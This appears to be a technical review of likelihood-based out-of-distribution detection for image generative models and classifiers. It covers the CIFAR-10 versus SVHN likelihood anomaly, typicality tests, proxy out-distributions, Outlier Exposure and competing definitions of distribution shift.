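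Le Lan and Dinh propose that, with unlimited data and model capacity, an invertible change of coordinates should not alter which inputs a detector rejects. Density thresholding violates this principle, but the likelihood ratio between the out-distribution density $q$ and the in-distribution density $p$ satisfies it, because the change divides both densities by the same factor, which cancels. Thresholding $p$ alone is equivalent to using the ratio with a constant $q$, and the cancellation fails only if the builder keeps $q$ constant after the change. A distribution that is uniform in one set of coordinates is generally not uniform in another, so a builder who thresholds density in both has tested against two different out-distributions.

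In one of their examples, nearly all the pixels are shades of black, about one in a thousand is white, and one in ten thousand is a particular dark gray. A person would pick out the white pixels as odd. But the black pixels spread over a thousand times as much color space as the white ones, so both have a density of about $10^{-3}$, while the dark gray has a density of $10^{-4}$. A perfect density model therefore flags the dark gray pixels but not the white ones.

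The effect is large for real photographs. In *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024) converted 20 CIFAR-10 images from red, green and blue (RGB) to hue, saturation and value (HSV). This lowered the images' log-densities by 0.18 to 1.76 bits per dimension. For a given image, the drop is the same under every model because it comes only from the volume factor. According to the accompanying blog post, *Per-Sample Gradients Show What Your Generative Model Knows*, dark colors take up much more room in HSV, so dark images lose the most. The spread among these 20 images, 1.58 bits per dimension, is larger than the gap of 1.07 between the averages for CIFAR-10 and SVHN. A change of color format could therefore reverse a detector's decision on some images.

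Two objections limit the argument. First, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath point out that an input P can never produce has density zero in every coordinate system, so no change of coordinates can give it a higher density than the inputs P does produce. Le Lan and Dinh answer that adding even slight Gaussian noise makes the density positive everywhere, and that deep models spread some probability over the whole input space anyway. This answer is convincing for learned models, but less so for the true P. Second, digital images are discrete, and relabelling them does not change their probabilities. Le Lan and Dinh concede that their construction does not directly apply to discrete data. A discrete model still has an implicit out-distribution, the uniform distribution over all possible images, but a change of coordinates cannot alter it.

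### The CIFAR-10 and SVHN anomaly

Glow's preference for house numbers surprised researchers because it has every appearance of a good model of CIFAR-10. It is a normalizing flow, an invertible network $f$ that turns an image into a list of numbers $z$ of the same length. Training pushes $z$ toward a standard normal distribution, whose density is $p_Z$. The likelihood then comes from the change-of-variables formula:

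$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

Nalisnick and colleagues found the same anomaly with grayscale images. A Glow model trained on FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, gave higher likelihoods to the handwritten digits of MNIST.

| Trained on | Bits per dimension on its own test images | Bits per dimension on the other dataset | What a model trained on the other dataset gives it |
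|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) | 2.057 |
| FashionMNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) | 1.262 |

Lower figures mean higher likelihoods. The CIFAR-10 model does almost as well on the house numbers in SVHN as a model trained on them. Models trained on ImageNet and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, also assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN than to their own training data. The ImageNet models did the same for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but by a modest margin.

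Several simple explanations failed. Averaging five separately trained models left the gap nearly unchanged, so an unlucky training run did not cause it. Stopping training early would not have helped, because SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout. The volume term, on the right of the formula, does not explain the anomaly either, because the anomaly persisted in a modified Glow whose volume term is the same for all images. The term had looked responsible because, in the unmodified model, $\log p_Z$ was slightly lower for SVHN, as one would hope, and the volume term more than made up for the difference.

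Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, measured how well low likelihood detects out-of-distribution images. The AUROC was 0.063 for a flow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN, and 0.987 with the two datasets exchanged. For a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, the figures were 0.064 and 0.996. An explanation therefore has to account for why detection fails in only one direction. It should also explain why models trained on CIFAR-10 do not generate SVHN's house numbers, despite giving them such high likelihoods.

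### Do house numbers lie inside the high-density region?

Nalisnick and colleagues proposed that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same average image but less variation around it. This is the $N(0,0.1^2)$ column of the table in many dimensions. They approximated the log-density near the common average $x_0$ by a quadratic, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_P[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac12\operatorname{Tr}\big\{H\,(\Sigma_Q-\Sigma_P)\big\}$$

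Here $H$ contains the second derivatives of $\log p$ at $x_0$, and $\Sigma_Q$ and $\Sigma_P$ are the covariances of Q and P. At a peak of the density $H$ is negative, so a Q with smaller variance than P has a higher average log-likelihood. Summed over pixel positions, the variances in the three color channels are 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10, and 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN. For the Glow with a constant volume term, the formula predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, whatever the model's parameters.

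A test also supported the explanation when moving every pixel toward middle gray, which reduces a dataset's variance, raised the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images. ImageNet has the largest variance of the color datasets, and the datasets' likelihoods under the ImageNet model follow the order expected from their variances.

However, the quadratic approximation is crude, and pixel variance cannot be the whole explanation. An entirely black image had the highest density of any input the researchers tried on a FashionMNIST model, even though it is not the average of clothing pictures. Relations between pixels must matter too. Kamkari and colleagues cite earlier work showing that flows of this kind concentrate on local detail and correlations between neighboring pixels. Neighboring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so their differences have a low variance under P. An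 image with even smaller differences gains a little likelihood at each of thousands of positions. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review, also points to low-variance directions that dominate the likelihood.

### The typical set

A model can assign high density to an input that it rarely produces. *Per-Sample Gradients Show What Your Generative Model Knows* illustrates this with 10,000 flips of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most likely sequence is all heads, but about 99.99% of the time the flips produce between 5,800 and 6,200 heads, because vastly more sequences have a number of heads in that range. Statisticians call the sequences whose log-probability is close to the average the typical set.

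Similarly, a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the center, but nearly all samples lie about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ away from it, where the density is lower by a factor of about $e^{1536}$. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) suggested that images of house numbers likewise lie in a region where a model trained on CIFAR-10 assigns high density, but that the region has too little volume for the model ever to sample from it.

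This is why their typicality test also rejects unusually high likelihoods. For a batch of $M$ inputs it computes

$$\hat\epsilon = \left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) \;-\; \hat H\right|$$

where $\hat H$ is the average of $-\log p$ over the training data. To set the threshold, the builder repeatedly draws batches of size $M$ from held-out in-distribution data and takes a high quantile of the resulting values. With a CIFAR-10 Glow and a false alarm rate of about 1%, the test caught 42% of SVHN batches at $M = 2$ and all of them at $M = 10$.

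The test fails when the out-distribution has likelihoods similar to those of the in-distribution. With CIFAR-100 as Q, it rejected only about 20% of batches even at $M = 150$. A Glow trained on CelebA gave CIFAR-10 images almost the same range of likelihoods as faces, so no threshold could separate them. Dauncey and colleagues applied the test to single images, using a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, and measured an AUROC of 0.86 against SVHN but 0.37 against CelebA.

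By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the typicality test is the best detector if $q(x)/p(x)$ grows with the distance of $-\log p(x)$ from its average. Such a Q produces more images of unusual likelihood than P does, but it matches P among images with the same likelihood. Celebrity faces differ from CIFAR-10 photographs in nearly the opposite way, since they have ordinary likelihoods but different content.

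Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath object that the choice of the typical set is arbitrary. For long sequences of independent draws that are each 1 with probability 75%, the typical set contains sequences with close to 75% ones and excludes the most probable sequence, which is all ones. Replacing one typical sequence with the all-ones sequence gives a set of the same size with slightly higher probability. The typical set therefore can't be preferred on the grounds that it is small and contains nearly all the probability. This objection weakens the general justification for the test, but not its results on SVHN.

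### Is the model simply wrong?

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath blame estimation error instead. They think it is reasonable to assume that the true distribution behind CIFAR-10 would never produce a house number. If so, the true density of a house number is zero, and a perfect model would separate the two datasets without error. On this view, the density rule is sound and Glow has learned the wrong density.

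They show by counting that the error can be tiny. Suppose that P gives equal probability to $10^6$ images and Q to $10^4$ different ones, and that a model matches P except that it spreads 1% of its probability evenly over the images of Q. Each image of Q then has probability $10^{-6}$, which is higher than the $0.99 \times 10^{-6}$ of each image of P, yet 99% of the model's samples still come from P. The average negative log-likelihood on P rises only from 13.8155 to 13.8256. If Q has just 100 images, moving about 0.01% of the probability has the same effect.

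Images of house numbers may well form a small set, because far fewer pixel arrangements are smooth than textured. Dauncey and colleagues calculated that all MNIST digits fit into a set of smooth images that takes up less than $10^{-116}$ of the input space's volume. A model can therefore assign this set a tiny share of its probability and still give each digit an enormous density.

One argument against the typical-set explanation is that if house numbers had high density under the true P, the two supports would overlap, and no detector could separate the datasets perfectly. A wrong model could also be a better detector than the true one. For a known Q, the ideal "wrong" model has a density proportional to $p(x)/q(x)$, because thresholding that density is the likelihood ratio test.

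They demonstrated this by treating a pretrained CIFAR-10 Glow as the true P, so that its density was known exactly. They then trained a second Glow on 40,000 samples from the first for only 50 rounds, and it fitted P worse (3.67 bits per dimension, compared with 3.45 for P itself). With CelebA as the out-distribution, the true density had an AUROC of 0.96 and the second Glow had 0.98.

This consequence follows directly from the lemma and is easy to reproduce, although Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath regard it as implausible for real datasets and use it as a reason to reject support overlap. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) uses $P = N(0,1)$ and $Q = N(2,1)$. The true density achieves an AUROC of 0.86, while the density of $N(-2,1)$, a bad model of P, achieves 0.92 because it penalizes large positive inputs. The same paper also fits Gaussians to the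 classes of a real dataset, and detection improves steadily as the fitted covariances are made less accurate. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that partly trained flows matched or, in most cases, outperformed fully trained ones. These results make it doubtful that a better fit to P will be enough to fix detection.

Kamkari and colleagues agree that the supports are probably disjoint, but dispute that poor fit causes the anomaly. They found that out-distribution images had higher likelihoods even than the model's own samples. If P is defined as the distribution of those samples, the model fits P perfectly, so the anomaly can arise without any estimation error. This does not settle whether the true density of CIFAR-10 is zero at an image of a house number. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath themselves call the assumption that it is zero untestable.

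### Entropy and dimension

An exact identity clarifies why the anomaly has a direction. For any model density $p$,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\log p(x)] = -H(Q) - \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)$$

where the entropy $H(Q)$ measures how unpredictable Q is, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}$ measures how badly $p$ fits it. A simple Q has low entropy, which can outweigh a poor fit. The figures from Nalisnick and colleagues allow a rough estimate, if each dataset's own model stands in for its entropy. House numbers are more predictable than CIFAR-10 images by $3.46 - 2.06 = 1.40$ bits per dimension. The CIFAR-10 model's poor fit costs them only $2.39 - 2.06 = 0.33$. The difference is the observed gap of about 1.07. With the datasets exchanged, entropy and misfit both count against CIFAR-10, and the anomaly disappears.

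Kamkari and colleagues attribute the entropy explanation to Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem and propose a related geometric one. They measure simplicity by local intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the model's distribution extends noticeably around an input. Their example is a mixture of two flat clouds in three dimensions. The large cloud contains 99% of the probability and extends over a distance of 1 in two directions. The small cloud contains the other 1% and extends that far in only one direction. If both clouds are 0.001 thick in their remaining directions, the density at the center of the small cloud is ten times that at the center of the large one, even though samples rarely come from the small cloud.

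Their detector accepts an input only if both its likelihood and its estimated dimension are high. For a flow trained on CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC from 0.063 to 0.936 against SVHN and from 0.391 to 0.655 against CelebA. The new figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the best pair of thresholds for each false alarm rate, which a builder could not pick without samples from Q. The weaker result on CelebA fits the explanation, since its faces are probably not much simpler than CIFAR-10 photographs.

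*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) directly changes the entropy of inputs. The method compares each input with stored training images and distorts it more strongly the less it resembles them, which lowers the likelihood of unfamiliar inputs. The correction worked even when the flow received only noise in place of the image, which suggests that most of the information comes from the comparison with stored images rather than from the flow's density.

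### Does anything need explaining?

Zhang and Wischik argue that it is not paradoxical for P to assign higher density to inputs from Q than to its own. Elementary probability predicts this when P is $N(0,1)$ and Q is $N(0,\varepsilon^2)$ with a small $\varepsilon$, where the average log-density under P is higher for samples from Q than for samples from P by $(1-\varepsilon^2)/2$. They separate outlier detection, which is deciding whether an input is unusual under P, from comparing two distributions. P's density can be used to detect outliers, but it is the wrong tool for comparing P with Q, because Q may consist of inputs that are not outliers under P.

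They are right about the logic, and the static example supports them because Glow's likelihoods are sensible as ratios against a uniform distribution. Explaining why natural image datasets fall into this pattern also requires facts about smoothness, entropy and volume. The pattern is not universal. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) concerns its rarity in tabular data.

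Researchers still disagree about what to change in likelihood-based detection. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still treats the "likelihood paradox" as an obstacle for flows. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) keep the flow but test the noise it maps each image to, instead of the likelihood. They found that out-distribution images map to noise that is highly unusual in ways the likelihood does not capture. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) fit a diffusion model to the features of a pretrained network instead of to pixels, and its likelihood performed on par with the best existing methods. The constant $q$ then represents features spread evenly over feature space rather than static, so the pretrained network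 determines which out-distribution the detector is best against.

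## What can stand in for an unknown out-distribution?

A builder who does not know Q can choose a substitute, called a proxy out-distribution, and run the likelihood ratio test against that. Zhang and Wischik show that several detectors that look unrelated all do this. If the proxy has density $\tilde q$, the OOD score is

$$S(x) = \log \tilde q(x) - \log p(x)$$

This is the best possible OOD score if the proxy happens to equal Q. Otherwise, its quality depends on how P, Q and the proxy relate to one another. If $p$ is exact, the average OOD score under Q exceeds the average under P by

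$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\tilde Q) - \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\tilde Q)$$

where each term measures how badly the second distribution fits the first. The detector benefits if P fits Q badly and if the proxy fits P badly, but it suffers if the proxy fits Q badly. In the earlier Gaussian example, suppose the builder chooses $N(3,1)$ as the proxy and Q turns out to be $N(-3,1)$. The sum is then $4.5 + 4.5 - 18 = -9$, which agrees with the AUROC of 0.02. The constant proxy fails on house numbers for the same reason.

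### Perturbed training data

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, make the proxy by perturbing the training data. They select each position of an input with probability $\mu$, usually between 0.1 and 0.2, and replace its value with a different one chosen at random. They then train a second model with the same architecture on the perturbed inputs and use its density as $\tilde q$.

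They assume that an input consists of two independent parts, a background $x_B$ and a meaningful part $x_S$. Perturbation should destroy the meaningful patterns but keep overall statistics, such as how much of a picture is empty. If both models describe the background equally well, it cancels:

$$S(x) \approx \log \tilde q(x_S) - \log p(x_S)$$

The alternative is therefore an input with an ordinary background and scrambled content.

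The first test of the likelihood ratio used PixelCNN++, a network that predicts each pixel from the preceding ones, trained on the clothing pictures of FashionMNIST. Its likelihoods had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of black pixels in an image. MNIST digits have more black, so the likelihood alone detected them with an AUROC of only 0.089, while the likelihood ratio reached 0.994.

The method was originally meant for DNA. A network was trained on sequences from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011, and sequences from 60 classes discovered after 2016 served as Q. The confounding statistic was the share of the letters G and C. The ratio raised the AUROC from 0.626 to 0.755. Bacteria genetically further from the known classes were easier to detect.

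This proxy should miss new classes made of familiar-looking parts. A clean photograph of a pickup truck resembles the CIFAR-10 training images far more than it resembles those images with a tenth of their pixels scrambled. In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) ran the published code on CIFAR-10 and measured an AUROC of 0.536 against CIFAR-100 and 0.126 against SVHN. Ren and colleagues had reported 0.931 for SVHN. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, but it makes the published SVHN result hard to rely on.

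### A general-purpose compressor

A lossless compressor such as PNG stores simple images in fewer bits than complicated ones. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, turn the compressed length $L(x)$, in bits, into a proxy:

$$\tilde q(x) \propto 2^{-L(x)}, \qquad S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x)$$

The proxy out-distribution covers images of any kind and makes simple images more likely than complicated ones. Each extra bit in an image's compressed length $L(x)$ halves its density under the proxy. The measured correlation between compressed length and likelihood under CIFAR-10 models is below $-0.9$, so subtracting $L(x)$ from the negative log-likelihood removes most of what the likelihood measures.

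*On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh, 2021) reports that the compressor FLIF uses an average of 4.19 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 images and 2.93 for SVHN images, which show house numbers. A PixelCNN trained on CIFAR-10 uses 3.12 and 2.13. Subtracting FLIF's figures from the PixelCNN's gives OOD scores of $-1.07$ for CIFAR-10 and $-0.80$ for SVHN, so SVHN now correctly has the higher score. But both scores are negative, so a threshold of zero, which Serrà and colleagues suggest as one possibility, would classify the average SVHN image as in-distribution.

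With Glow and FLIF, their AUROC against SVHN rose from 0.083 to 0.950. However, they used the model's training images to represent P. When they used CIFAR-10 test images as Q, the AUROC was 0.618 instead of the expected 0.5, so the detector was partly separating training images from new ones. In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020) repeated the SVHN test with PNG, using unseen images to represent P, and got an AUROC of 0.754.

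A compressor has no model of objects, so it should fail to distinguish a pickup truck from the trucks in CIFAR-10, which compress about equally well, and the AUROC against CIFAR-100 was only 0.573. The correction can also damage a detector that already works. With SVHN as P and CIFAR-10 as Q, the complexity of the photographs helps to detect them, and subtracting the PNG length reduced the AUROC from 0.983 for likelihood alone to 0.744.

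### A model of local features

Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh train the proxy on the same images as the main model but restrict what it can learn. Their full model predicts each pixel from all preceding pixels:

$$p(x) = \prod_d p(x_d \mid x_1, \dots, x_{d-1})$$

The local model $\tilde q$ predicts each pixel from only the preceding pixels at most three rows or columns away. It learns edges and textures, and its samples look locally consistent but show nothing recognizable. The alternative is thus an image with the textures of P but no overall arrangement.

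| Test images | Full model (bits per dimension) | Local model | Average OOD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 3.25 | −0.13 |
| CelebA | 3.33 | 3.35 | −0.02 |
| SVHN | 2.13 | 2.13 | 0.00 |

Knowledge of larger structures helps the full model on CIFAR-10 but barely helps on faces (CelebA) or house numbers (SVHN). The AUROC was 0.949 against CelebA and 0.969 against SVHN, compared with 0.602 and 0.113 for the full model's likelihood.

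This detector should miss changes that affect only texture. If a faulty camera adds an unfamiliar fine pattern to a photograph of a dog, both models assign the image a lower likelihood, and most of the change cancels in the ratio. As the neighborhood grows, the local model approaches the full one, until the ratio is the same for every image. Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh did not test against CIFAR-100, because they consider its classes to overlap with those of CIFAR-10.

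### A model of images in general

Schirrmeister and colleagues train one Glow model on CIFAR-10 and another on 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web. They use the second model as $\tilde q$, so the alternative is web images in general. They chose this proxy after finding that Glow models trained on quite different datasets rank images almost identically by likelihood, with rank correlations above 0.96. Dividing one model's likelihood by the other's removes what the two likelihoods have in common.

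With SVHN as P and CIFAR-10 as Q, this ratio had an AUROC of 1.000, so it avoids the damage that PNG caused. However, it requires two models of the same type. Combining the CIFAR-10 Glow with a PixelCNN++ trained on the general images lowered the AUROC against SVHN from 0.939 to 0.166, because the two types of model differ in how well they fit each dataset and these differences no longer cancel.

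A proxy based on web images should do worse on inputs that are rare on the web. In a test on brain scans, one type of magnetic resonance image served as P and three other types as Q. Likelihood alone scored 0.533, and the ratio with the web-image proxy scored 0.683. The ratio with a proxy trained on all four types of scan scored 0.783, which was higher because the proxy's training data included images from Q.

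The table shows how these proxies compare when P is CIFAR-10. The models differ between rows, so small gaps mean little.

| Proxy | AUROC against SVHN | AUROC against CIFAR-100 | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.088 | 0.517 | Schirrmeister and colleagues |
| Perturbed training images | 0.126 | 0.536 | Bitterwolf and colleagues |
| PNG compressor | 0.754 | 0.573 | Schirrmeister and colleagues |
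| Local features | 0.969 | not tested | Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh |
| General images | 0.939 | 0.668 | Schirrmeister and colleagues |

Much of this research was meant to fix the failure on SVHN. Three of the proxies fix it, but none of the proxies tested on CIFAR-100 works well for detecting that dataset.

### Label entropy as a proxy

Detectors that use a classifier's output do not mention a second distribution, but Zhang and Wischik find one for them too. Let $H(y(x))$ be the entropy of the predicted class probabilities, which is zero if the classifier is certain and highest if all classes are equally likely. A detector that rejects inputs with high entropy is a likelihood ratio test against

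$$\tilde q(x) \propto e^{H(y(x))}\, p(x)$$

since dividing by $p(x)$ leaves only the entropy. They remark that they know of no work on what this distribution looks like. The formula gives some idea. With ten classes, $e^{H}$ lies between 1 and 10, so the proxy produces only inputs that P can produce, and favors the most ambiguous ones over the clearest by at most a factor of ten. It is a distribution of confusing CIFAR-10 images. The detector should miss any unfamiliar input that the classifier confidently assigns to a class, as often happens with house numbers.

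Practically any OOD score $S$ can be written as a likelihood ratio in the same way, by defining $\tilde q(x) \propto e^{S(x)} p(x)$ afterwards, so being able to write a detector this way is no evidence that it is good. The framework is more useful when the proxy is defined independently of the score, as perturbed data or web images are, because a builder can then ask whether it resembles the inputs they expect.

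### Training on example outliers

A builder can also use example outliers to train the classifier itself. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, do this by adding a second term to the usual loss. If $f_k(x)$ is now the probability that the classifier assigns to class $k$, they minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[-\log f_y(x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \tilde Q}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log f_k(x)\Big]$$

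The first term rewards correct labels on the training data. The second is lowest when the classifier gives all $K$ classes the same probability on an outlier. With ten classes, this uniform prediction has a loss of 2.3, while a prediction of 99.1% for one class and 0.1% for each of the others has a loss of 6.2. After training, the OOD score is one minus the confidence, as in the plain baseline.

For CIFAR-10, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, excluding images that also appear in CIFAR. Training used none of the test out-distributions. The AUROC averaged over them rose from 0.893 to 0.978 for the CIFAR-10 classifier and from 0.731 to 0.879 for a CIFAR-100 classifier, which were large gains in 2018.

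Outliers can improve generative models in a similar way. Schirrmeister and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 Glow model to give web images a lower likelihood than the general model does. This raised the AUROC of the likelihood ratio between the two models from 0.668 to 0.845 with CIFAR-100 as the out-distribution.

### Which methods amount to the same detector?

The most direct use of outliers is a binary discriminator, a network trained to tell samples of P from the training outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues compare other methods with it by asking what each would compute if training were perfect. The ideal discriminator outputs the probability that $x$ came from P:

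$$r(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x) + \lambda\,\tilde q(x)}$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight of outliers relative to normal data. By Bayes' rule, $1 - r(x)$ ranks inputs exactly as the likelihood ratio does. They prove that several other methods also produce this ranking:

- the ratio of two generative models, one trained on P and one on the outliers
- a single generative model, if the outliers are uniform noise
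- a classifier with an extra "background" class for outliers, if the OOD score is the probability of that class
- energy-based detection, which trains the quantity $-\log\sum_k e^{f_k}$, computed from the classifier's raw outputs, to be low on P and high on outliers

Outlier Exposure is different. At any input $x$, its training targets are the true labels with weight $r(x)$ and equal class probabilities with weight $1 - r(x)$. The loss is lowest when the prediction equals the average target. If $m(x)$ is the highest class probability that an ideal classifier for P would give, the confidence becomes

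$$\frac{1}{K} + r(x)\Big(m(x) - \frac{1}{K}\Big)$$

The OOD score therefore depends on both how ambiguous the class is and how likely the input is to be an outlier. For example, with ten classes, an ambiguous image with $r = 0.9$ and $m = 0.5$ gets a confidence of 0.46, while a clear image with $r = 0.5$ and $m = 1$ gets 0.55. Outlier Exposure rejects the ambiguous image first, although the clear one is five times as likely to be an outlier.

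Bitterwolf and colleagues describe a case where a discriminator detects outliers better than a classifier trained with Outlier Exposure. The classifier must name the country that issued a one-euro coin, but half of the training photographs show the side that is the same in every country. The training outliers are poker chips. The ideal classifier gives every country the same probability for the common side, and Outlier Exposure trains it to do the same for poker chips. It therefore cannot separate the common side from poker chips, and its AUROC against poker chips is at most 0.75. A discriminator separates the coins from the chips easily.

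Most of the methods were trained with the same architecture and schedule. The table gives the average FPR95 over five combinations of in-distribution and training outliers. For each combination, the methods were tested on several datasets that had not supplied training outliers.

| Method | Ideal ranking depends on | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier, no outliers | $m$ | 60.8% |
| Outlier Exposure | $r\,(m - 1/K)$ | 19.5% |
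| Background class, using its own probability | $r$ | 19.3% |
| Background class, using the highest other probability | $r\,m$ | 19.6% |
| Discriminator sharing layers with a classifier | $r$ | 18.9% |
| The same discriminator combined with its classifier | $r\,m$ | 18.4% |

Training with outliers cuts the error by two thirds, but the choice among these methods makes little difference. The discriminator does better when it shares layers with a classifier. With CIFAR-10 as P and the photo collection OpenImages as training outliers, its FPR95 was 19.6% with shared layers and 23.5% without.

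### How far does a proxy carry over?

The proofs of equivalence assume perfect training, so they do not determine what a real network does with inputs unlike both P and the training outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a discriminator to tell CIFAR-10 images from uniform noise. It detected the noise perfectly, but its average AUROC on seven other out-distributions was 0.46. Ren and colleagues had earlier trained a discriminator to tell FashionMNIST images from perturbed images. Its AUROC on MNIST digits was 0.455, while the likelihood ratio of two generative models, which would rank inputs the same way under perfect training, reached 0.994.

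Real images as training outliers carry over better, but the choice of images matters a great deal. With CIFAR-10 as P and CIFAR-100 as Q, Bitterwolf and colleagues report these AUROCs:

| Training outliers | Discriminator (shared layers) | Outlier Exposure | Plain classifier, no outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.552 | 0.883 | 0.878 |
| OpenImages | 0.683 | 0.900 | 0.896 |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 0.948 | 0.948 | 0.878 |

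The discriminator trained on SVHN detected new house numbers perfectly but was little better than guessing on CIFAR-100. Outlier Exposure did much better because its OOD score also uses the classifier's uncertainty about the class, which does not depend on the outliers. In the last column, the outliers themselves contributed almost nothing until they came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the source of both CIFAR datasets. Removing the CIFAR pictures from the training outliers prevents direct overlap, but the remaining pictures still come from the same source as the test images. The results with OpenImages are probably a better guide to what a builder can expect from an unrelated collection. They are also more relevant now, because the creators of 80 Million Tiny Images withdrew it after other researchers found offensive pictures in it.

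Training on outliers can improve far-OOD detection even when the outliers look nothing like the test inputs. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a house-number classifier with natural photographs as outliers, and its AUROC on emojis and similar icons rose from 0.964 to 0.998. Variety among the outliers helped more than their number. A CIFAR-10 classifier detected outliers much better after exposure to 30 CIFAR-100 classes than to 10, but further classes added little. Using only 50,000 of the web images gave almost the same results as using all of them.

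Synthetic outliers were less successful in these experiments. When Hendrycks and colleagues added noise to training images and used the results as outliers, the classifier learned to recognize the noise and became no better at detecting anything else. They also tried images from a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce images that another cannot tell from real ones. Training on these images raised the average AUROC for CIFAR-10 only from 0.881 to 0.896, and then training on real web images raised it to 0.972. RBC Borealis' *Out-of-distribution II*, an overview of such methods, describes later attempts to generate images that are close to the known classes but belong to none of them.

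Even real outliers fail as stand-ins if they differ from the training data in some trivial way. When Bitterwolf and colleagues shrank the outlier images with a different resizing method, the discriminator reached 100% accuracy in training by detecting the resizing, and did not generalize to other out-distributions. Outliers closer to P make such shortcuts less likely. However, when Hendrycks and colleagues gave more weight to difficult outliers, detection improved on the hardest test images but became slightly worse on noise.

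The discriminator trained on web images did as well as any other method, so RBC Borealis is too general when it states that training a classifier directly on outliers works poorly in practice. Its reason, that the examples do not span everything that could occur, does fit the result with SVHN as training outliers. Zhang and Wischik suspect that real images work better than altered training data because they resemble the test out-distributions or overlap with them, but they consider it an open question whether proxies generalize. If they are right, large photo collections should help least where the relevant anomalies are not photographs of other things. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) found that random natural images were not very informative as outliers for a dataset of manufactured products. A scratched metal part looks far more like an intact one than like a web photograph, so anyone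 who wants to detect scratches would probably have to collect or imitate them.

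## Which changes in the data should count as out-of-distribution?

Before choosing an out-distribution or a proxy for one, a builder has to decide which inputs the detector should reject. Researchers disagree about this. Suppose a classifier is trained to recognize cats, dogs, horses and a few other animals, but not otters, from sharp photographs. It then receives a blurred photograph of a cat, a sharp photograph of an otter and a picture of a house number.

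| What counts as out-of-distribution | Blurred cat | Otter | House number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any departure from the training distribution | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| New classes only | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| New classes, and changes in appearance that make predictions unreliable | Reject if the blur hides the cat's features | Reject | Reject |
| Inputs that this classifier gets wrong | Reject if the classifier mislabels it | Reject | Reject |
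| Inputs more typical of a named alternative Q | Depends on Q | Depends on Q | Depends on Q |

The first four definitions agree on the otter and the house number, so their dispute is mainly about the blurred cat.

### Only new classes

The mainstream view is that only semantic shift counts. In the survey by Yang and colleagues, an input is out-of-distribution for most tasks if its label is not among the training labels. A classifier can still label a blurred cat correctly, so the builder should try to make it robust to blur. But even a robust classifier can't label an otter correctly if "otter" is not one of its possible answers.

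The survey makes exceptions. A program that learned to play one game is not supposed to act in a different environment. In medical or privacy-sensitive applications, the builder may want predictions only for inputs from exactly the training distribution, in which case the detector should reject the blurred cat too. To cover these cases, Yang and colleagues offer a second definition, under which a detector looks for inputs to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". The builder decides where the model should generalize, so even on the mainstream view the definition depends on the application.

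Covariate shift can turn into semantic shift. If a photo of a cat is so blurred that nobody could recognize the cat, it is unclear whether "cat" is still the right label.

### Changes that make predictions unreliable

In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue that a detector should reject some covariate shifts, especially in medicine. A change in appearance can hide or distort what a classifier needs, even though the possible labels stay the same. The classifier may still assign high confidence to its answer, which may even be right by luck. They consider such an answer untrustworthy and want the detector to reject the input.

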